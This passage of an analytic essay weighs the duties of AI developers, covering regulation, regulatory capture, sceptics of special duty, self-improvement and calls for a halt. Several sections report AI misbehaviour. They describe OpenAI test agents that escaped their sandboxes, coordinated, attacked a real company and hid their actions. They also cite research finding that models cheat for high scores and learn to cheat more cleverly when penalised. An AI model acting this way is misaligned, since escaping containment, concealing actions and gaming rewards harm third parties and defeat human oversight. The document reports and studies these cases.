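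Amodei's case for law needs fewer assumptions than Hibbard's, because it holds even if every owner means well. But it justifies only a common minimum of safety and a common limit on speed, whereas Hibbard wanted the public to have a say in what the AI values. A company can support such limits without agreeing to give the public that say.

Builders sometimes act without a law. Anthropic admitted evaluators and postponed its training run before any law required it to. But such voluntary steps aren't permanent. Diario TI reports that Amodei presents them as experiments, and Tech Trenches objects that the delay will last only until Anthropic is satisfied, with Anthropic deciding what "satisfied" means. Hibbard made the same complaint about the words "good" and "valid". A statute wouldn't automatically solve this problem. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accuses Anthropic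 of writing one safety framework to comply with Californian law while keeping another as its real policy.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Many critics think the developers' sudden enthusiasm for law is an attempt at what economists call regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that established companies that can afford large legal teams will write the rules and shut out newcomers, Freedom Bunker reports. According to NDTV, critics close to the White House also say the companies want to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors.

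The companies reply that they would be subject to the rules themselves. Lehane wants the rules to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, exempting start-ups and leaving open models, which anyone can download and adapt, unrestricted. Amodei says that the regulation Anthropic has supported applies entirely or mostly to frontier companies, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to ease the requirements for smaller ones.

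Whether Amodei's assurance is true depends on how a bill defines the frontier. Hot Air claims that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, while the leading models now use about 10^27. The law could then cover a company that uses a hundredth as much computation as the leaders. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26. If Hot Air describes the draft correctly, this is a serious objection to the assurance, and it will become more serious as computing gets cheaper and smaller companies reach the threshold. The burden on those companies would still depend on what the law requires, since filing a short report is much easier than hosting a team of evaluators.

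Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as a scheme to shield large companies. In passages that thezvi quotes, he says that a federal law should mostly set a floor, with states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a developer from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite on both points.

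Anthropic still has an interest in a common rule. It warned investors in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, as Tech Trenches points out. A law that imposed the same measures on OpenAI and Google would remove much of that disadvantage. Anthropic could want comparable companies to face the same requirements without wanting to impose them on newcomers. Karpf finds this interest suspicious even so, because the government would be ordering Anthropic's competitors to adopt the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does.

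He worries more about who controls the inspectors. He asks who would pay embedded evaluators, and predicts that if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He thinks bank supervisors, Amodei's model for the scheme, do their work only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Hot Air goes further, claiming that the outside auditors are separate from Anthropic only on paper. METR was not paid for its assessment, which counts against the crudest version of this charge, but it did depend on Anthropic for access.

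Karpf objects to letting the industry shape the law, and Hibbard would have agreed. Hibbard had predicted that powerful institutions would try to manipulate the arrival of advanced AI to protect their position, so he wanted the public and its elected representatives to push for regulation. Representative Greg Casar of Texas replied to Amodei's November essay that blog posts are nice but "Laws are better", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, which is far more than Anthropic or OpenAI has asked for.

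## The view that builders owe no special duty

Yudkowsky and Hibbard disagreed about how to make builders behave, but both assumed that people who build general-purpose AI owe the public something that the makers of bridges and web browsers don't. Many people doubt this, though few of them think developers are free to be careless. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is sceptical of most talk about AI catastrophe, still says that AI developers need to account for its real risks. The doubters reject only an extra duty concerning the system's goals, which a developer would have just because its system is general or can help improve itself.

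They have four separate reasons, and someone could accept any one of them without the rest.

### Builders already want a safe product

Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Yudkowsky about AI in the late 2000s, pointed out that "friendly AI" could mean either a friendly project, which treats the losers of the race decently, or a friendly product, an AI that cooperates with its creators instead of rebelling against them. The distinction helps clarify the quarrel of 2003, since Hibbard was mostly afraid of unfriendly projects and Yudkowsky of unfriendly products.

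Hanson thought the inequality a race creates is usually tolerable. Where it isn't, projects could merge, share information or buy shares in each other. He took the last idea from Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers profiting from the First World War. A banker whose country is threatened can fight or buy control of the country threatening it.

As for products, Hanson thought builders already had fairly strong incentives to avoid making an AI that turns on them. He wasn't writing about duty, but his remark suggests an argument against a special one, because there seems little point in imposing a duty to do what people already want to do. However, parents have a duty to feed their children even though they usually want to, so self-interest can at most make it unnecessary to enforce a duty.

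The prospect of its own losses doesn't always stop a company from taking too much risk. Suppose a company will gain $100 billion if a launch goes well and lose $100 billion, which is everything it has, if the AI runs out of control. On average, it profits from launching as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%. If the disaster would also cost other people $10 trillion, the launch is worthwhile for everyone together only if that chance is below about 1%. The limit rises to about 10% if other people would gain $1 trillion from a success, but the company would still accept far more risk than it should.

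Hanson conceded this for extremely destructive AI, and saw some grounds for wider regulation in that case. But he expected most failures to come from poor judgement, with builders overestimating their control over their AI. He was particularly worried about the leaders with the most biased judgement. For example, ten leaders might assess the same design, which really has a 10% chance of disaster, and each would go ahead if they put the chance below 5%. Nine see the danger and hold back, but the tenth puts the chance at 3% and launches, even though the group's average estimate was about right.

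He therefore wanted leaders to agree on how serious the problem is. If they all thought it was very serious, he expected them to take nearly the right amount of care by isolating their AIs, testing the AIs' values and slowing down enough to track progress. He suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices combine their opinions, might produce that agreement better than a safety theorist promoting a solution. Such markets could work for small accidents, but they are poorly suited to human extinction because nobody would be alive to collect a winning bet.

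Some leaders now say publicly that the danger is very serious, which allows a rough test of Hanson's expectation. Salon's *If AI kills us, don't blame the machine* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warning that things could go "very wrong very quickly". It also quotes Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. AI development continues anyway. Anthropic postponed a training run by six weeks or more, which shows some caution but seems well short of what a 10% chance of everyone's death would call for.

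Salon suspects that such warnings are partly advertising. If so, the leaders may not agree that the danger is serious, and Hanson could still be right about what they would do if they did. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI development was out of control. His resignation is hard to see as advertising, but he wasn't running the company, so it doesn't show what its leaders believe.

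A simpler problem with relying on self-interest is that a developer can want a safe product without knowing how to make one. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, and he thinks none of the proposed fixes can yet be counted on. Christiano co-invented one of the main training methods and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. If he is right, a company that wants an honest AI could unknowingly sell a dishonest one that had passed every test.

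### Safety depends on how people use a model

Harmful requests to a model often look the same as harmless ones. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a criminal emails people a link to a malicious website. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the website, which isn't part of the model's input, so a developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. They make a similar point about biological weapons, since most of what an attacker would need to ask is ordinary biology.

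People who hold this view want defences, such as email scanners that block known malicious links, mainly where attacks arrive. If safety depends on context, much of the duty seems to belong to those who supply the context, such as a hospital that connects a model to its patient records.

Narayanan and Kapoor, however, were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents. They also held that developers should morally bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the good ones, although the law had no means of making them pay. They wanted outsiders to lead the search for possible misuse, because a company may prefer not to find out. If it discovers that its model can be used for hacking and has no way to prevent this, it must either withhold the model or knowingly release a hacking tool.

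Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, made a much broader case. They aren't calling AI trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as "normal". They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt those products, and they expect the major economic and social effects to take decades. They argue that people can and should stay in control of AI throughout, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They would rather make society resilient to shocks than restrict AI on the assumption that a superintelligence is coming. They think such restrictions will make matters much worse if it never comes.

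But slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through adoption. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that traditional safety engineers assess a system in the setting where people will use it. For a self-driving car, they consider the road layout and speed limits. The paper calls this downstream safety. Upstream safety concerns properties that don't belong to any one application, such as a model's ability to evade human control. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the 2024 essay, likewise argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that it takes skill to tell which.

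The Hugging Face attack arose entirely from OpenAI's own testing, and no customer had misused or misconfigured anything. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when they broke out of the test and attacked a real company. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them apart, and expected them to work independently. Some tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The agents found a way to communicate, divided up the work and looked for other ways to satisfy the test, and some tried to hide what they were doing.

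Kapoor and Narayanan have since changed their minds on this point. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and favour standards for how those companies govern themselves.

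They keep much of the original view. They think known methods would have prevented the attack. They also think the agents' behaviour came to light while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, as one would expect if the dangers grow gradually. And they think extra money is more likely to do good if companies spend it on control, which limits what agents can do, than on alignment, which tries to give them the right goals.

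Kapoor and Narayanan therefore accept a serious duty of containment but give less weight to a duty concerning an agent's goals. Similarly, we expect a laboratory that studies dangerous viruses to keep them in, not to make them harmless. Containment has a practical advantage, because an inspector can check whether an agent has internet access far more easily than she can check what its goals are. But an agent, unlike a virus, could study its containment and look for ways out. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that control is not a solved problem and that it will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest enough in it. A developer that isn't sure its containment will hold has a strong reason to care what its agents would do if they got out.

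Talk about an AI's goals can also get in the way of ordinary accountability. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are now investigating the Hugging Face attack. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators may end up making OpenAI's defence for it if they concentrate on the models' behaviour and neglect the environment the company designed and its managers' decisions. The warning is fair, but training is one of those decisions too. A company that chooses to reward agents for finishing tasks by any means can be held responsible for what they learn from that reward.

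*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a Cornell graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The essay argues that we should expect such accidents and even welcome them, since they prompt people to prepare for deliberate attacks. Perhaps so, but the comparison doesn't help excuse the builder, because a jury convicted Morris of a crime even though he hadn't meant to do any damage.

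### Delay costs lives

In his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that people will die if AI is slowed down, because it could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and many other causes. He described deaths that AI would have prevented, had it been built, as a form of murder. If he is right, the usual duty is reversed, and a builder who pauses for more safety tests is more to blame than one who does not.

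In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) treats the manifesto as an example of cyberlibertarianism, which sees democratic governments as obstacles to innovation and freedom. This may describe the manifesto's politics accurately, but it doesn't answer the point about lives.

About 60 million people die each year. If an advanced AI would prevent one death in a hundred, about 300,000 more people would die during a six-month delay. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1 in 27,000 chance of killing everyone also amounts to about 300,000 deaths on average. The delay is therefore worth it if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 27,000. If the AI would prevent every death, which is surely too hopeful, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more than about 1 in 270.

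Both thresholds are far below Hubinger's estimate of more than one in ten. But a delay saves lives only if it reduces the risk, and a six-month pause may not do that if nobody learns anything about safety or a more careless developer takes the lead. Someone who puts the total risk at one in a million will also side with Andreessen, at least on these figures. So the disagreement is mainly about how large the risk is and whether waiting reduces it.

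The word "murder" adds nothing to the calculation, and most people wouldn't accept it in similar cases. If a company spends another six months testing a drug, some patients will die who might have lived. We may think the company is too cautious, but we don't think it has killed them. If it skips the tests and the drug turns out to be poisonous, we do think it has killed the patients who took it.

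More recent arguments for speed tend to concern particular uses of AI. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, worries that fear of self-improving AI will lead to bans on AI progress in fields like biomedicine, where he expects a revolution soon. *AI is not normal technology* bases its case for speed on rivalry between countries. It calls the belief that AI can be controlled without technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong", but also insists that the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

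These are good reasons to hurry with a medical model or with software that finds and repairs security flaws. They are weaker reasons to hurry with every general-purpose system, and they don't justify neglecting a system's goals, since a defensive system that pursues the wrong goals is itself a threat. Andreessen's argument has the same limit, because AI saves lives only if it does what people need it to do.

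OpenAI has as much to gain from speed as anyone, but it has become less sure that speed is a duty. The Indian Express reports that in September the company disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its technology and warned that development could not responsibly continue at "maximum speed for much longer". Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now so that institutions are able to stop them later, when it matters most.

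### Using AI to improve AI is ordinary

Ball drew the distinction between weak recursion, in which AI helps people improve AI, and strong recursion, in which AI improves AI alone. In November 2026 he used it to argue that much of the alarm about self-improvement is misplaced. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* gives his post as OpenAI's vice-president of Strategic Futures. Ball writes in a personal capacity, but his employer would lose a great deal if governments banned what he defends.

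He agrees that letting AI direct the development of the next AI with little or no practical human oversight is a bad idea that no amount of progress would justify, and he supports laws and norms against it worldwide. He also wants the largest companies to accept embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits. But he opposes a ban on using AI as an input to better AI.

Ball points out that even humans have never managed strong recursion, because each generation adds to what the next one knows but doesn't design its children's brains. He doubts that Anthropic has managed it either. METR's estimate that the company's models are improving about twice as fast concerns well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually specify those tasks, following objectives set by managers. A ban would also block useful work, since the skills that might help someone design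 a poison can also help a chemist find a new material. Developers already use AI to watch for misbehaving agents and to study how models work inside, and Ball thinks safety research would be far harder, perhaps impossible, without this help.

This is a strong case against a ban, but it's much less convincing as a case that weak recursion in AI is just like weak recursion in iron. A smith's iron tools don't influence what the next batch of iron will be for, whereas a model that helps train its successor can pass on its own faults, even if a human approves every step. In Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the law professor Jonathan Zittrain adds that people may ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", so that after a few generations the descendants could be quite different from the original. A developer that uses a model to help train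 its successor therefore has a particular need to check what the old model contributed to the new one's goals, and it can do so without giving up the practice.

Some sceptics think even strong recursion would be less dramatic than people fear. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the fear to the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger than it is now just to sustain itself. In a simplified version, a ten-point improvement leads to only one or two more points, which lead to a fraction of a point, and the total levels off at about eleven or twelve. Naam admits he could be wrong and the data are poor. *Does it really matter if there's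 an intelligence explosion?* cites Dwarkesh Patel for the opposite view, that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to superhuman within a few years.

If Naam is right, developers will have more time to catch a fault before it spreads through several generations of models. But they will still have to look for faults, because a self-improvement loop can pass them on even if it levels off.

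The line between weak and strong recursion is also unclear, because a company could cross it by small steps. Its staff might keep approving each change to the next model long after they had stopped understanding the changes. Ball rules this out, since he wants humans to be in control in fact as well as in name. But somebody then has to decide how much understanding is enough and what to do when staff no longer have it. In *AI #197*, thezvi observes that many people say they don't want to hand the future over to AI, but that strong forces will push that way and saying a handover is not the plan does not amount to having a plan.

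Narayanan has come to a position close to Ball's. In July, he wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In September, commenting on Anthropic's index of Claude's research, he argued that handing tasks to AI is a long way from self-improvement. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify precisely, and he welcomes the resulting bottleneck because it keeps people in control. A fully closed loop could remove that bottleneck, so he considers such a loop a more important and more practical target for regulation than models above a computing-power threshold.

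That is a special rule for self-improving AI, and it comes from one of the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology. Narayanan also quotes OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

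## The view that builders must not proceed until safety is shown

OpenAI has promised not to take one future step, fully autonomous self-improvement, until it is safe. Some people think the same condition should apply now to training more capable systems in general. In their view, a developer doesn't meet its duty by doing safety work alongside development, however hard it works, because nobody yet knows how to make the goals of a superhuman system safe. They think a developer that can't tell whether such a system will be safe shouldn't build it.

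Some people inside the leading companies accept much of this. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to a plan for aligning superintelligence. He thinks the risk from present models is low but worries about what recursive self-improvement might produce. He still works at Anthropic, so he and the advocates of a halt disagree mainly about whether building may continue without a plan. Coxon, who resigned, asked researchers whether they want to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind".

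Engineers usually learn from failures. Aircraft became safe partly because investigators studied crashes. Advocates of a halt think this method won't work for a system that can outwit its makers, because the first serious failure may leave nobody alive to study it. Tests on weaker systems may not help much either. A model that can't escape its overseers has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, so its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do if it could escape.

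This argument is strongest if people quickly lose the ability to correct AI. If they lose it gradually, developers will see partial failures, such as the Hugging Face attack, and may learn enough from them in time.

### From relinquishment to an enforced halt

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, gave an early and famous version of this view in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, April 2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and intelligent robots more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and small groups might make them without rare materials or large factories. He proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind them. He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons.

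Yudkowsky replied in 2001 that Joy kept writing "we" as if humanity could make a decision together. If it could, he argued, it could also end world hunger, and more easily. At most, he thought, the United States and most other countries might ban AI. Computers would keep improving, so AI would come within reach of the countries that had not banned it, then of rebel factions, and finally of a lone hacker. He suggested that advocates of relinquishment first rid the planet of nuclear weapons as a test case, since these have few civilian uses.

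He granted that relinquishment might work for human cloning, where opponents would only need to keep the practice rare. He thought opponents of AI would have to stop anyone from building it even once.

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. Although he had earlier called a worldwide halt impossible, he argued for one in a Time article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023). He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. Under his proposal, governments would track sales of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap as training methods became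 more efficient, and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

Within a few years he regarded *Creating Friendly AI* as obsolete, and in essays from 2008 he described realising that an AI built on ideas he had understood so loosely could have been a catastrophe. He still hoped then that a small group would work out the theory before anyone built the machine. In the *Time* article he wrote that there was no plan, that nobody could decipher what was happening inside the largest models, and that making superhuman AI safe could take decades.

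His view of the public had also changed. In 2001 he expected popular fear of AI to produce unworkable laws. In 2023 he wrote that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. He found this saner than what he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that developers grow modern AIs rather than craft them, and so don't control what goals the AIs end up with. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. They want an international authority to monitor AI chips, and suggest limiting anyone it doesn't monitor to as few as eight of the best chips of 2024.

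### What the campaigns of autumn 2026 asked for

Most campaigners in autumn 2026 asked for less than this. On 24 September, during the UN General Assembly, three AI governance organisations published AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". The signatories complain that companies now set, measure and judge their own limits, and want governments to use those limits as the starting point for a common threshold that independent experts verify.

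They also want an independent authority to make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, including systems that a company uses only internally. This detail matters because a company can use a model to build its successor without ever selling it. Their other demands are as follows:

- Governments should clarify who is liable for harm.
- Outside auditors should choose what to test and be free to publish what they find.
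- Companies should report and investigate serious incidents quickly and publicly.
- Governments should be able to respond to a crisis together, with the means to shut systems down.

By 28 September, 22 organisations and nine individuals had signed. They included the Future of Life Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Steve Omohundro, who had argued in 2008 that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to resist correction.

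In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), policy director of the Future of Life Institute, wanted countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done". He gave only the institute's view, in response to a call by more than 27 heads of state and government to keep AI under human control. The piece, published on 28 September, also urged countries to invest in hardware verification, technology that would let rival powers check how each other's AI chips are being used, and opposed any law that would shield the companies from liability.

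The campaign of 18 November had a narrower target, Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published the "MisAnthropic" statement on the eve of the company's stock market debut, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that at least 80 people signed it. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and two Nobel laureates, Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow.

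The signatories accused Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. The National quotes them as urging people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The Future of Life Institute's release backing them, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), quotes different wording, including a call to curb the company's political influence.

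Neither wording is a demand to stop building AI, which helps explain why people with such different views signed. Soares signed, but so did Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute and also signed, went further in the institute's release. He said Anthropic should immediately stop its drive for self-improvement and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too.

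Aguirre also claimed, without citing a survey, that most experts expect people to lose control if AI systems are allowed to improve themselves autonomously. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. The poll gives his claim little support, but it doesn't refute him, because it is old and didn't ask about self-improvement. More recently, over 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

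Other proposals differ in what they would stop. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, wants to ban only fully autonomous self-improvement, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Dean Ball, who opposes most such restrictions, would accept nearly the same rule. By contrast, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre headline *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

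They also differ in what would end the halt. Brakel would wait for research. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, issued in March, calls for no race to superintelligence without broad scientific consensus and strong public support, according to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Requiring public support gives the public the say that Hibbard wanted, but it makes the halt much harder to end, because the public could refuse a system that every expert thought safe.

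### Who has to prove what

Most of these proposals place the burden of proof on the builder. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, defends this by arguing that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, because it lets a species change its surroundings faster than it can foresee the consequences. The argument is unusual, since most people who worry about AI fear that it will have the wrong goals.

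Klotz draws his evidence from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy themselves with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. Mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, partly because they breed slowly. Traits such as small bodies and flexible diets helped animals survive the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, but intelligence doesn't appear among them. He concludes that nobody has established the long-term value of general intelligence, and that even a well-aligned AI might inherit its dangers.

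The comparison with horseshoe crabs has two weaknesses. Horseshoe crabs are a family of species, whereas humans are a single species, and a species typically lasts a few million years. Klotz also picks lineages that survived, but the great majority of species that ever lived are extinct, and nearly all of those lacked general intelligence. His better point is that humans are the only species known to have invented several ways of wiping itself out, but one species over one century is very little evidence to generalise from.

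He then applies the precautionary principle. In the version he gives, when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone precautions. He infers that advocates of general-purpose AI must show that its risks are manageable, and that opponents needn't show that they are unmanageable. He adds that this doesn't amount to a ban.

This argument doesn't show that the builder must prove anything. Even if uncertainty is no excuse for inaction, a regulator could take precautions and carry the burden of proof itself. Klotz needs a stronger principle, but Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strict precautionary principle forbids every option, because inaction has risks too. If Andreessen is right that delaying AI causes deaths, precaution seems to count against delay as well.

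A better case for putting the burden on builders, which doesn't rely on evolution, is that they know more about their systems than anyone else, receive much of the profit, and endanger people who haven't agreed to the risk. Holding back a safe system delays its benefits, but the harm from proceeding with an unsafe one may be permanent.

But someone has to decide how much proof is enough. If builders had to supply the kind of mathematical proof that Goertzel and Pitt thought was far off, the requirement would in practice be a permanent ban, regardless of what Klotz intends. A developer whose own alignment lead puts the chance of extinction above one in ten would still be far from meeting a lower standard, such as showing that the risk is below one in a million.

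Anthropic once accepted a limited form of the burden. In its 2023 policy, it promised not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if competitors went ahead, Exame reports. It abandoned that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

### When a doubtful ban is worth attempting

The burden-of-proof argument concerns what builders ought to do. In 2001, Yudkowsky objected that trying to stop them might make everyone less safe. He compared a plan that carried a fixed 20% risk with a rival that offered a 5% chance of complete safety but was far worse overall. A ban that will probably fail resembles the rival plan.

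We can use the same reasoning to work out how likely a ban must be to succeed before it is worth trying. Let *p* be the chance that the ban works, *r* the risk of catastrophe if no one tries a ban, and *f* the risk after a failed attempt. If a successful ban removes the risk entirely, the risk of catastrophe when someone tries one is (1 − *p*) × *f*. Trying a ban therefore reduces the risk only if *p* is greater than 1 − *r*/*f*. With the 2001 figures, where *r* is 20% and *f* is 90%, the ban needs more than about a 78% chance of working, but in the example it had 5%.

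The chance of success a ban needs in order to lower the overall risk depends on the risk without a ban and the risk after a failed one. Suppose the risk without a ban is 10%, close to Hubinger's estimate, and a failed ban would raise it to 15%. The ban then needs about a one in three chance of working. If a failed ban would leave the risk unchanged, any chance of success is enough.

Yudkowsky came to believe that building superintelligence with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. If the risk *r* is 95%, a ban is worth attempting at anything above a 5% chance of success, even if a failed ban would make catastrophe certain. He could therefore favour a halt in 2023 using the same arithmetic, without thinking the halt likely to work, because the important change was in his estimate of the danger.

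The formula makes the ban look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the risk that would remain if the halt ended and building resumed. If that risk were 2% in the example with 10% and 15%, the required chance of success would rise from 33% to about 38%.

Campaigners may also fail to get a ban passed, in which case the companies carry on much as before and *f* is probably close to *r*. It would be more dangerous if governments passed a ban and somebody evaded it. Yudkowsky described in 2001 how open research on safe goals would then collapse, AI projects would disappear from public view, and the advantage would pass to countries or factions less likely to care about safety.

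He also predicted that people who want to ban AI wouldn't plan for it arriving anyway. The campaigners of 2026 don't fit that description very well. The signatories of 24 September asked for incident reports, audits and ways to shut systems down, all of which would be useful if development continued.

### Who would build it instead

The most practical reply to Yudkowsky's 2001 argument is that the lone hacker he described hasn't appeared. Frontier training now needs a few very large data centres. A site like Colossus is hard to hide because it needs vast amounts of electricity and gives off a lot of heat. The chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. A government that wanted to find the leading projects could start with these sites and suppliers.

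This reply is good for now but may not last, because a given level of ability takes fewer chips as training methods improve. AI that speeds up AI research will presumably find such improvements faster. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect this, since Colossus has 25,000 times as many chips as their limit of eight. The visibility of large data centres makes it easier to stop the next frontier model, but it helps much less with finding someone who keeps nine chips, just over the limit, in a place like a garage.

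History offers some support to each side. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although researchers were announcing plans to do so when Yudkowsky wrote in 2001. But few people want to clone themselves, whereas AI earns its developers billions of dollars. Joy's example was biological weapons, but after the Soviet Union signed the treaty that banned them, it secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in the world.

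Critics of a halt often say that China would cheat. *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, from Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, claims that stopping the race would cede the future to China. This is a serious objection to an American ban, but a weaker one to MIRI's proposal, which, as Dossier describes it, asks the United States to work with China and to put all AI chips in declared facilities where inspectors can monitor them. Dossier calls this tyranny. The word is excessive, but an authority able to inspect every large computer and restrict research would have a great deal of power, and its supporters need to explain who would restrain it.

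Such an agreement would also take time. In a June essay, Anthropic pointed out that countries had managed to verify missile treaties but had needed decades to build the systems and the trust, and that "we don't have that much time". Știrile ProTV's *Nu știm ce urmează, învață singură* (2026) gives the passage in Romanian. Some AI executives expect recursive self-improvement within three to five years, according to TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026). This is a reason to start work on Brakel's verification technology before a treaty is in place.

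Until there is a treaty, a careful developer can argue that stopping alone would only help its competitors. Anthropic has said that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it "lets the least cautious actors catch up". *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack*, an opinion piece in Mint, quotes this statement and asks why an intelligence explosion would be any safer if it started at Anthropic.

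The benefit of having a careful developer in the lead depends on how much care reduces the risk. If a careful developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 50% chance, a ban that stops only the careful one would make catastrophe much more likely. If nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, the two figures may be 90% and 95%, and the careful developer's lead would make little difference. Anthropic's argument for staying in the race therefore requires some reason to think that its methods would work on a superhuman system. By Hubinger's account, the company doesn't yet have a plan for that.

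## Whether creating the risk creates a duty, and whether competition excuses it

Three of the four positions take it for granted that building a dangerous system puts the builder under an obligation to strangers. We can set out the argument for this as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Building general-purpose or self-improving AI exposes people to a risk of grave harm that they haven't agreed to.
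2. The builder can foresee that risk.
3. The builder is better placed than anyone else to reduce it.
4. Anyone who exposes others to a grave risk without their agreement, can foresee it and is best placed to reduce it has a duty to take reasonable care to do so.
5. So builders of such AI have a duty to take reasonable care to reduce the risk.

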